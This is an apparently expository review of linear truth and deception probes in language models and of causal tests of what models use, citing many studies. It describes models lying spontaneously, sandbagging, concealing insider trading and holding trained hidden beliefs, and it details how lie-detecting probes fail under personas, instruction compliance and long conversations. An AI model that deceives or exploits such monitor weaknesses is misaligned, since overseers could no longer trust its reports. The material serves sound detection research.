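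Hiding negations better would not solve the underlying problem, which is that properties other than truth are also consistent. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. "True and commonly believed" is therefore as consistent as "true". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition in CCS, and reports experiments in which unsupervised methods find some other prominent feature instead of knowledge.

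### Truth, belief and lying

Labels don't rule out every property that could be mistaken for truth either. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear to them. For such statements, "true" nearly coincides with "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "written in the style of Wikipedia". Some of these properties are easy to separate from truth, but separating all of them would require statements like "We are morally responsible for our choices", which nobody can label with confidence.

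They also argue that even an accurate truth probe may not measure what the model believes. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong. You can forecast perfectly by reversing them, but your forecasts are not his opinions, and he will keep investing according to his own. Training rewards a probe for matching the labels, so it may similarly turn information in the activations into answers that play no part in the model's own processing. Harding's criteria, which they adopt, exclude such cases by requiring that the system use the information. The criteria also require that a representation be able to misrepresent the property.

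Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for belief representations: accuracy, coherence (a statement and its negation should not both come out as probable), uniformity across subjects, and use. They do not think the difficulties show that models lack beliefs. In their earlier paper, they argue that tracking what is true could help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question.

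The dispute affects lie detection because, on the usual definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. That definition goes back to work by the philosopher Don Fallis. Researchers need a substitute for belief that they can measure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats answers that stay consistent across related questions as beliefs.

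von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use a different definition. For them, a model lies when it contradicts what its default assistant persona would consistently say without an incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies whenever it calls the Earth flat. On the usual definition, this is a lie only if the model still believes that the Earth is round while playing the part, and it is unclear how to find that out. Their reason for the choice is safety, since users see the same false claim whatever the model's internal reason for making it. But a probe that follows the flat-earther's views fails only by their definition, and someone who holds the usual one could say that it works.

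### From false statements to deception

A model that reads a false statement is not deceiving anyone, so later researchers varied the model's instructions. In a 2025 study of strategic deception, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told the model to be either honest or dishonest and asked it for a fact. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), both versions of the prompt continue with the same true fact, cut off five words before the end so that it could still turn out true or false. The probe uses only the model's activations on the unfinished fact, whose words are identical in both versions.

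Bajwa and Poesio call such data context-defined, because only the earlier prompt differs. In content-defined data, the prompt stays the same and the answers differ. A probe for truth or deception may instead detect the instruction to deceive if it is fitted on context-defined data, or which answer is more probable if it is fitted on content-defined data.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) describes a probe that seems to detect the instruction to lie. He asked Gemma 3 models factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts, and his probes separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. However, the models answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, despite the instruction to lie. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 on examples where the model lied and 0.998 on examples where it didn't. The probe may be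 detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or just the prompt itself, but it is not detecting whether the answer is a lie. On examples from MASK, the same probe's AUROC was 0.147.

### Answers from mistaken personas

Role-play lets researchers get false answers from a model without asking for them. Von Klinski and colleagues gave three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) system prompts for 15 personas who are wrong about the world. Five are real, such as a conspiracy theorist, five are fictional, such as a British wizard, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the persona without dictating answers. A typical one is "You are a staunch flat-earther".

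Claude Opus 4.8 helped write and refine yes/no questions on which each persona's views conflict with the facts. Three models each answered every question in one short sentence, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. A language model judge kept only the questions for which all three gave a clearly true answer as the assistant and a clearly false one as the persona. One of the researchers then reviewed the remaining 1,630 questions by hand and kept 1,486. With two answers per question from each model, the total is 8,916 responses.

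They tested eight linear probes from earlier work and added a chat version of the one trained on simple statements. Most of the eight differ mainly in their training data:

- The statement probe, after Marks and Tegmark and Bürger and colleagues, learns from true and false statements and their negations.
- Zou and colleagues' probe compares the same true facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful.
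- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues contributed three probes. One uses the instructed facts described above, one uses characters with an incentive to lie, and one takes the difference between "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?"
- Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, has the model answer a question honestly or deceptively, asks "Did you lie?", and fits the probe at the model's reply.
- Cundy and Gleave's probe learns from answers that repeat or contradict information in the same prompt.
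- MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe takes the difference between "yes" and "no" as answers to "Are you a helpful AI?"

On the original responses, most of the probes looked good. But in this data every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe that detected only the system prompt would have a perfect AUROC. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt and ran the probes again. The prompt could no longer reveal which answer was true. The results for Llama were:

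| Probe | AUROC, original prompts | AUROC, same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Statements, chat version | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructed facts | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, characters | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| Cooney | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 |
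| MacDiarmid and colleagues | 0.549 | 0.325 |

The instructed-facts probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and Cooney's from 0.901 to 0.328. At 0.328, a probe ranks the false answer above the true one about two-thirds of the time. Both probes would have seemed fairly reliable from the first column alone.

Mixing in off-policy text is not enough to explain the drop. The true answers were off-policy under the flat-earther prompt, since the model would not have given them in that role. But when both answers were placed after the assistant prompt, where the false answers are off-policy, Cooney's probe rose to 0.991 and the instructed-facts probe to 0.819. A more likely reason for the drop is that under a persona prompt the true answer is both improbable and contrary to instructions.

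### Setting truth against its rivals

Three further tests separate these possibilities by making truth run against one suspected property at a time.

Llama normally assigns true answers a higher likelihood than false ones. In 83% of the original response pairs, the true answer had the higher average log-probability per token. The test reverses this with a quiz that gives a point for each wrong answer. In every example, after a long run of mostly wrong answers, the model assigns a higher probability to the next question's wrong answer than to its true one.

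In the persona belief test, the system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so neither 42 nor 13 disobeys it. The probe then scores both replies.

**Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", uses the wrong brackets, while the false answer, "[11]", uses the right ones. Other items require round brackets, so bracket shape alone does not reveal which answer is true.

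| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements, chat version | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructed facts | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, characters | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Cooney | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
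| Cundy and Gleave | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |

Most of the compliance scores are far below 0.5. Cundy and Gleave's probe, which was the steadiest on the personas, ranks the obedient answer above the true one almost every time. Only the deception probe passes, but it gets the original persona responses and Nora's arithmetic backwards.

Klein's formula T + αN helps to interpret these numbers. Let T be 1 for true answers, N be 1 for obedient ones, and α be any positive number. In the compliance test N = 1 − T, so the score is

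α + (1 − α)T.

The AUROC is 1 if α is below 1 and 0 if α is above 1. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that compliance has more influence than truth, but the probe may still respond to truth. Similarly, compliance may have some influence even when the AUROC is 1, for the reason Klein gives.

The three tests also don't cover every rival explanation. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on them, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Something else about the personas must have caused the low score.

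### Training items that demand the false answer

To make a more robust probe, von Klinski and colleagues extended the training data for the chat version of the statement probe with questions that the model is instructed to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt instructs the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled as true and "No" as false. On these items, the model assigns the false answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so the true answer is less likely as well as contrary to the instruction.

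On Llama, this probe had an AUROC of 0.980 on the original responses and 0.976 when both answers followed the persona prompt. It scored 1.000 on all three tests. The researchers changed one thing at a time to find out what had helped:

| Version | Same persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Statement probe, read at the statement's last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
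| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to answer wrongly added, same topics | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Changing the token accounts for most of the improvement on the personas but has almost no effect on the compliance problem, which only the added instructions fix.

The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed the training data to separate those properties from truth. The persona results are stronger evidence, since the training data contained no personas. They also mostly hold on the other models. When both answers followed the persona prompt, the AUROC was 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, though Cundy and Gleave's probe scored slightly higher on Gemma 3, at 0.934. Fictional personas were the hardest. On Gemma 3, the AUROC for the British wizard was only 0.693, possibly because the model's training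 text describes his world in so much detail that facts about it are entangled with facts about ours.

The researchers list several limits. They set each persona with a system prompt and used single-turn conversations, whereas in practice models tend to drift into strange personas over long conversations. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters. They also expect that many more rivals exist and that their probe may fail on some of them.

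The researchers discarded questions that the default assistant got wrong, so its belief and the truth coincide on every remaining item. The results therefore cannot show whether the probe tracks belief or truth. Separating them would require questions on which the assistant is consistently mistaken. The researchers also computed the AUROC within each persona and averaged the results, so a probe could score well and still need a different cut-off for each persona.

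### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most deception probes are trained on models told to lie, but a deployed model would usually lie without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two cases in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive. Others only gave it a reason to, and a second language model judged whether the reply was deceptive.

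| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception worked just as well on instructed deception, but training on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception. The gap was larger for probes that also classified the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, such a probe identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The directions for the two settings overlapped only partly. Averaged over the reply, their cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.01 for random ones.

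On an instructed dataset, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous cases. Luikham suggests two other explanations. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the obvious ones, or the judge's noisier labels may have made the probe less reliant on details of the setting. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only one model.

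Cooney tested detectors on 13 models that had been trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. He verified these beliefs by looking for them in the models' written reasoning. On ordinary prompted lies, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four of his detectors worked better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the two activation probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, still worked fairly well (balanced accuracy 0.82), partly because the verification had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

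### Choosing directions that transfer

If a probe transfers badly, the activations may lack the information or the probe may be using the wrong part of them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to find out which. They fitted probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to reports that conceal insider trading (AUROC 0.706) and to sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests (0.606).

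They then computed the principal components of the training activations, the directions along which those activations vary most, and kept the top 100. Probes trained directly on the new data, using only these 100 directions, reached 0.936 and 0.869. These directions therefore contained the information, but the original probes had weighted it badly.

Next, they added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved performance on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 for the reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. A developer couldn't normally do this, because it requires labels from the situation the probe is supposed to handle. Selecting the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not improve on the full probe.

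As a substitute, a language model looked at the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated how well that difference would generalise. Using the 19 best-rated components gave scores of 0.881 for the reports and 0.662 for sandbagging, achieving 78% and 25% of the possible improvement. Reading the examples can evidently expose some superficial cues, but the modest gain on sandbagging shows that a plausible description is not enough to ensure generalisation. The study covers only one model and one training set.

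### Truth directions that flip during a conversation

A probe can also go wrong partway through a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted truth probes on Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions. They supplied both answers to each question and read the activation at the "Yes" or "No". Their measure is the margin,

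Σ [score of the true answer − score of the false answer],

summed over a set of questions. It is positive if the probe works and negative if it is inverted.

Their first probe inverted once a short exchange established that it was "opposite day" and every answer should be wrong. They then added opposite-day questions to the training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues added instructions to answer wrongly. The new probe still failed on longer conversations, including one in which the model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about the topic of conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

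The model's answers changed in the same way. Before the chakra conversation it answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly. Afterwards it answered none of them correctly, but still got 95% of general questions right. When the researchers replayed an argument between two copies of a model, the margin for questions about consciousness swung back and forth depending on which copy's turn it was. The margin hardly changed after the model had written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the representations follow the role the model is playing, and its underlying knowledge has probably not changed.

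The tests covered only a few conversations, and some of the questions about consciousness have no known answer, though the chakra conversation avoids most of that ambiguity. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so testing a probe on a small model could miss it.

Von Klinski and colleagues' probe might flip too, because training on similar items did not prevent the flip here. Their probe reads a different token and was trained on different data, so it may do better, but they did not test it on long conversations.

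### A procedure for testing rivals

A company might train a probe to flag false answers from its support model. If most false answers in its records come from the model agreeing with customers who are wrong about the refund policy, the probe may learn to detect agreement rather than falsehood.

1. **List the rivals.** Compare the true and false examples and write down everything else that differs. The system prompt, the model's role and its instructions belong on the list, along with the answer's probability, style and length and whether it agrees with the customer.

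2. **Build a set that opposes each rival to the label.** For agreement, this means customers who are right about the policy, with true answers that agree and false answers that disagree. The researcher should also check that the set does what it is supposed to do, as von Klinski and colleagues did by measuring the probability of each answer in the likelihood test.

3. **Score the existing probe on each set.** An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the rival has more influence than the label. One near 0.5 can mean that the two roughly cancel out or that the probe doesn't work on this kind of text at all, and a fresh probe trained on part of the set can help to tell which.

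4. **Retrain on the old and new examples together.** Using only the new ones would replace one shortcut with its opposite, because disagreement would then predict false answers perfectly. Bajwa and Poesio mix the two in their data on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Honest agreement with a correct user makes up 29% of their negative examples, so a probe that detects only agreement will get those wrong.

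5. **Retest on rivals and formats that the training data did not include.** A set that contributed to training can only show that the retraining worked. Kumar followed this rule with writing styles. His probe for the largest Gemma 3 model fell to chance when the model wrote in unusual styles, so he added four styles to the training data, including pirate and formal academic, and tested on four others, including Shakespearean and slang. The average AUROC was 0.983.

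A failure in the last step adds a rival to the list, and the company then needs a new untouched set for the next test. It should save at least one set of long, real conversations for the end, because the personas and the chakra conversation both exposed failures that simpler tests had missed.

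## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can track the right label and still read information that the model ignores. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* demonstrates this with small pre-transformer networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained one network only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with any judgement, and another on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. Probes then predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy from the first network and 82.9% from the second.

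Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that both networks started with. With random starting vectors, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8% but stayed almost equal. A transformer can carry unused information just as easily, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

The probe scores about the same whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher has to intervene by changing the activation at one layer and letting the model compute the remaining layers from the changed version.

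### Removing the probe's direction

The simplest intervention removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (ŵᵀh)ŵ.

With ŵ = (1, 0), for example, h = (3, 5) becomes (0, 5). The original probe now gives every activation the same score. Researchers often conclude that the model needed the label if its accuracy drops, and that it didn't need the label otherwise. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the activations usually still encode the label.

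Jiang's example is an activation that stores a binary label y twice, h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first coordinate has ŵ = (1, 0), so the intervention gives h′ = (0, y). The original probe stops working, but a new probe fitted on h′ reads y from the second coordinate without any loss. The rest of the model fails if it reads the first coordinate, even though the label is still available, but its output doesn't change if it reads the second, even though that output depends entirely on the label.

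Jiang then checked this on five kinds of small network, including a transformer and Mamba, which passes a running memory along the text instead of using attention. The tasks were to track whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even (parity), to compose permutations, and to track how deeply brackets are nested. For the transformer on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before the removal, and a new probe fitted afterwards also reached 1.000. For Mamba on parity, the figures were 0.987 and 0.988. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. Even so, the removal lowered task accuracy on brackets by close to a third. Such a drop shows that the model is sensitive to the removed direction, but not that it needs the label.

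The activations may also vary very little along the probe's direction. If the researcher standardises the coordinates before fitting, converting the weights back divides each one by its coordinate's standard deviation, so coordinates that hardly vary get large weights. In a pretrained Mamba, the parity direction accounted for no more of the activations' variance than a random direction. Removing it reduced task accuracy by 0.02%, but we would expect such a small drop whether or not the model uses parity.

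### Removing every direction a linear probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection repeats the removal until there is nothing left to find. The researcher fits a linear probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe on the result, removes that direction too, and stops when no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. If the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the removed directions, the combined effect is

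h′ = h − BBᵀh.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this erasure to find out what BERT needs when it predicts words. They erased one label at a time from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Removing hundreds of directions does damage whatever they contain, so they also removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%:

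| Erased label | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
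| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes can easily decode where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Parts of speech clearly matter, since erasing them did much more damage than removing random directions. The evidence is weak for dependency relations, though Elazar and colleagues conclude that they matter too. Erasing them left only 30 of 768 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When they hid the word from BERT, accuracy fell to 4.7% with either kind of removal, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses these relations.

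When the word to be predicted was hidden, erasing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations lowered its accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began to predict words like "rotate" and "final" in place of "and" and "a".

A second control checks whether the erasure removed more than the label. Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each erased activation and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for most labels but only to 74% for dependency relations, so erasing dependency relations must have removed other information too.

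Later layers can also rebuild information that was erased from an earlier one. When part-of-speech information was erased from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. An unchanged output after an early erasure may therefore mean that the model recovered the label from other information.

Jiang applied the same erasure to the small networks and measured the damage as a relative drop,

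(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% on a task where guessing gives 50% is a relative drop of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. On parity and permutations, removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Erasing up to 100 directions produced relative drops between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while erasing random subspaces of the same size produced drops of at most 0.039. Most of the networks' above-chance accuracy therefore depended on representations that had looked unused when only one direction was removed.

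On the bracket task, removing 100 of the 128 directions is too destructive to be informative, because even removing random directions causes relative drops between 0.31 and 0.64. When only 32 were removed, the transformer's relative drop was 0.83 for the probe's directions and 0.04 for random ones.

Erasure reduced relative accuracy on parity by 0.71 in the transformer Pythia-160M and by 0.89 in Mamba-130M, both pretrained models fine-tuned on the task. Erasing matched random subspaces reduced it by less than 0.03. The erasures were only partial, with 4 of 16 across both models and two tasks reaching chance before the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

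One small Mamba showed the opposite pattern. Probes read parity from this type of network with the 0.987 accuracy mentioned above. In one of its four training runs, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, close to guessing, yet the network still solved the task as well as before. The near-perfect probe accuracy therefore did not show that the network relied on those directions. The network may have used parity in a nonlinear form or taken it from elsewhere.

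### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

It seems natural to intervene at the layer where the probe works best. Jiang compared the two for models fine-tuned on the bracket task, removing a single direction at each layer (layers count from 0):

| Model | Number of layers | Layer with the best probe | Probe accuracy there (%) | Layer where removal does most harm | Loss there (points) |
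|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 98.8 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 99.0 | 19 | 46.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 98.8 | 9 | 21.2 |

At Mamba's most readable layer, the removal reduced performance by less than one point. Jiang lacked the compute to run the full erasure layer by layer, so these figures measure how fragile each layer is to losing one direction. They vary widely between runs, but the best probe layer was never the most fragile one. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT with the word visible, the erasure did the most harm near the top of the model, although edge probing places parts of speech near the bottom.

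### Erasing a label with the smallest possible change

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated fitting with a formula. It rests on a theorem: no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as log loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. To erase a label from linear probes, it is therefore enough to make the class averages equal. LEACE does this while moving the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance:

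r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall average. W whitens the activations, so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part in which the class averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result removes that part from the activation. With two classes, the formula becomes

r(h) = h − [wᵀ(h − μ) / wᵀδ] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is now the covariance of all the activations together. For two classes, this w points in the same direction as the LDA probe. LEACE measures how far an activation's LDA score is from average, then moves the activation along δ until the score is average.

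In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class averages differ by δ = (1, 1), and the LDA direction is w = (1, ¼). With classes of equal size, the average positive example lies at (½, ½) relative to μ. Its LDA score is 0.625, and wᵀδ is 1.25, so LEACE subtracts half of δ and moves the average to (0, 0). It moves the negative average there too. Projecting out (1, ¼) instead would leave a difference of (−0.18, 0.71) between the averages, and a new probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.60, down from 0.79.

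Removing one direction can therefore be enough to stop linear probes from recovering a two-class label, but that direction must be the difference between the class means, and a fitted probe usually finds a different one. This helps explain why the iterative method needs so many directions. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing a difference-of-means steering vector is the same as LEACE when the activations are centred and whitened.

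*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not extend to AUROC, because a linear score can be informative by that measure even when its average is the same for both classes. For example, suppose every negative scores 0, while a third of the positives score 2 and the rest score −1. Both averages are 0, but reversing the scores gives an AUROC of 0.67.

The model's nonlinearity is a bigger problem for testing whether it uses the label. In the earlier example of a label that applies when exactly one of two features is present, the class averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and the next MLP can still compute the label. *LEACE* also proposes erasing the label at every layer in turn, which prevents later layers from restoring it in linear form but does not remove nonlinear information.

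### Removing features that the task needs

Erasure can also make a model appear to use a label that it doesn't use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on a correlated feature even when the intended feature separates the classes perfectly. In their example, a researcher wants to remove gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions.

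Suppose each activation has the coordinates (profession, gender), and the classifier uses only profession. The gender probe's training data contain women at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and men at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The gender coordinate alone separates women from men with a margin of 1, while the direction (1, 1)/√2 does so with a margin of √2. A probe that maximises the margin therefore gives profession as much weight as gender.

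Projecting out the tilted direction turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). A woman at (1, 3) and a man at (1, −3) have the same profession, but the projection moves them to (−1, 1) and (2, −2), where the classifier gives them different professions. The classifier loses accuracy even though it never used gender, and under amnesic probing this loss would count as evidence that it did.

Comparing with random directions wouldn't reveal this mistake. Restoring the label wouldn't either, because a retrained classifier could add the known gender back to the mixed coordinate and recover the professions of all four training examples. Kumar and colleagues also prove that further rounds of projection cannot undo the mixing. In their experiments, the method removed more of the task's features as the correlation between task and concept grew, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

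LEACE solves this example. The average woman is at (0, 2) and the average man at (0, −2), so δ points along gender alone. LEACE turns (a, b) into (a, −a) and leaves the profession coordinate unchanged. But if more of the women in the data had profession scores of 1, the averages would differ in profession too. Any method that guarantees linear erasure would then have to remove that difference, because the theorem requires every coordinate to be uncorrelated with the label.

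A later method, SPLINCE, erases the label while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. This helps in building a fairer classifier but is awkward for testing whether the model uses the erased label, because it protects the accuracy that the test is meant to measure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each value of the task label. The average activations for men and women can be equal overall and still differ among nurses, for example. None of these methods can identify which part of a correlated pair is the intended label, so the probe's training data still need balancing.

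### Swapping the subspace between two inputs

Replacing a label's value often tests a more specific prediction than removing it. Take "The boy with the keys opens the door" and "The boys with the keys open the door". The researcher runs both up to the verb and replaces the part of the first activation that lies in the probe's subspace with the same part of the second:

h₁′ = h₁ − BBᵀh₁ + BBᵀh₂.

If the subspace carries the subject's number and later layers use it, replacing this part of the activation should switch the model's output from "opens" to "open". That switch would show that the replacement is sufficient to change the output, but not that this part is necessary, because the model may have other copies of the number information.

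In Jiang's experiments on pretrained Mamba, swapping the whole activation at one position in layer 22 recovered 97.5% of the difference in output between an intact and a corrupted parity input. Yet none of the single directions Jiang removed on this task did noticeably more damage than a random one.

A subspace swap can change the model's output even if the model doesn't use that subspace on ordinary inputs. Jiang cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues in which such a swap works by activating a normally dormant pathway. For example, suppose the first coordinate is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but the model never uses it. The second coordinate is always 0 on ordinary inputs but would affect the verb if it changed. Swapping along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a plural into a singular sentence turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), and the verb may change because the second coordinate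 is now −1. Swapping each coordinate separately would reveal the problem, because neither swap would change the verb.

### Steering along the direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv.

If the output changes as predicted, and random vectors of the same length do not have this effect, the model's later layers respond to v. They may still not depend on v in ordinary use, because a large α can produce activations that never occur without the intervention.

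The best direction for prediction is usually not the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports this for all six of its main combinations of model and concept, and steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. The two-dimensional example suggests why. Adding δ = (1, 1) to the average negative activation gives exactly the average positive one, but adding a multiple of the LDA direction (1, ¼) cannot. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers, the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering with them worked much better.

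Failed steering is weak evidence that the model does not use a label. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at one layer had an effect that faded within a few layers, but steering across a range of layers changed the output. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) includes a direction trained directly to change the output, which helps distinguish whether steering fails because the direction was badly chosen or because adding any vector has limited effect.

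A weak probe can also produce a null result. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with a model giving way to the user. In three models whose probes scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778, the removal reduced changed answers only in the model with the highest score, by 4.8 percentage points, although even the weakest probe was significantly better than chance. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, and the layers with better probes are not always better layers to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared layers in speech-recognition models and found a correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit of 0.004 in one setting and 0.643 in another.

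### Scoring the intervention itself

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measures whether an intervention changed the intended property and left others unchanged. It uses separate validation probes, fitted on different data in which the intended property is independent of the others.

Completeness compares the validation probe's output after the intervention, P̂, with the goal P\*. Selectivity compares its output for a different property before and after:

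completeness for a replacement = 1 − d(P̂, P\*)

completeness for a removal = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] d(P̂, P\*)

selectivity = 1 − d(P_before, P_after) / m

where d is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities), k is the number of possible values, and m is the largest distance possible from P_before. This is unrelated to the selectivity of control tasks, which compares real labels with random ones.

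Suppose an intervention is meant to make "boy" plural in "The boy with the keys opens the door". Afterwards, the validation probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probability that the nearer noun, "keys", is plural drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The largest possible change is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two,

2 × 0.9 × 0.67 / (0.9 + 0.67) ≈ 0.77.

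An intervention that did nothing would have perfect selectivity, but its completeness would be close to 0 and so would its reliability.

Canby and colleagues found no method that was reliable at every layer of BERT. Linear interventions did better in later layers and nonlinear ones in earlier and middle layers. Replacing a value was far more reliable than removing it, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. They conclude that the strongest criticisms of causal probing apply mainly to removal.

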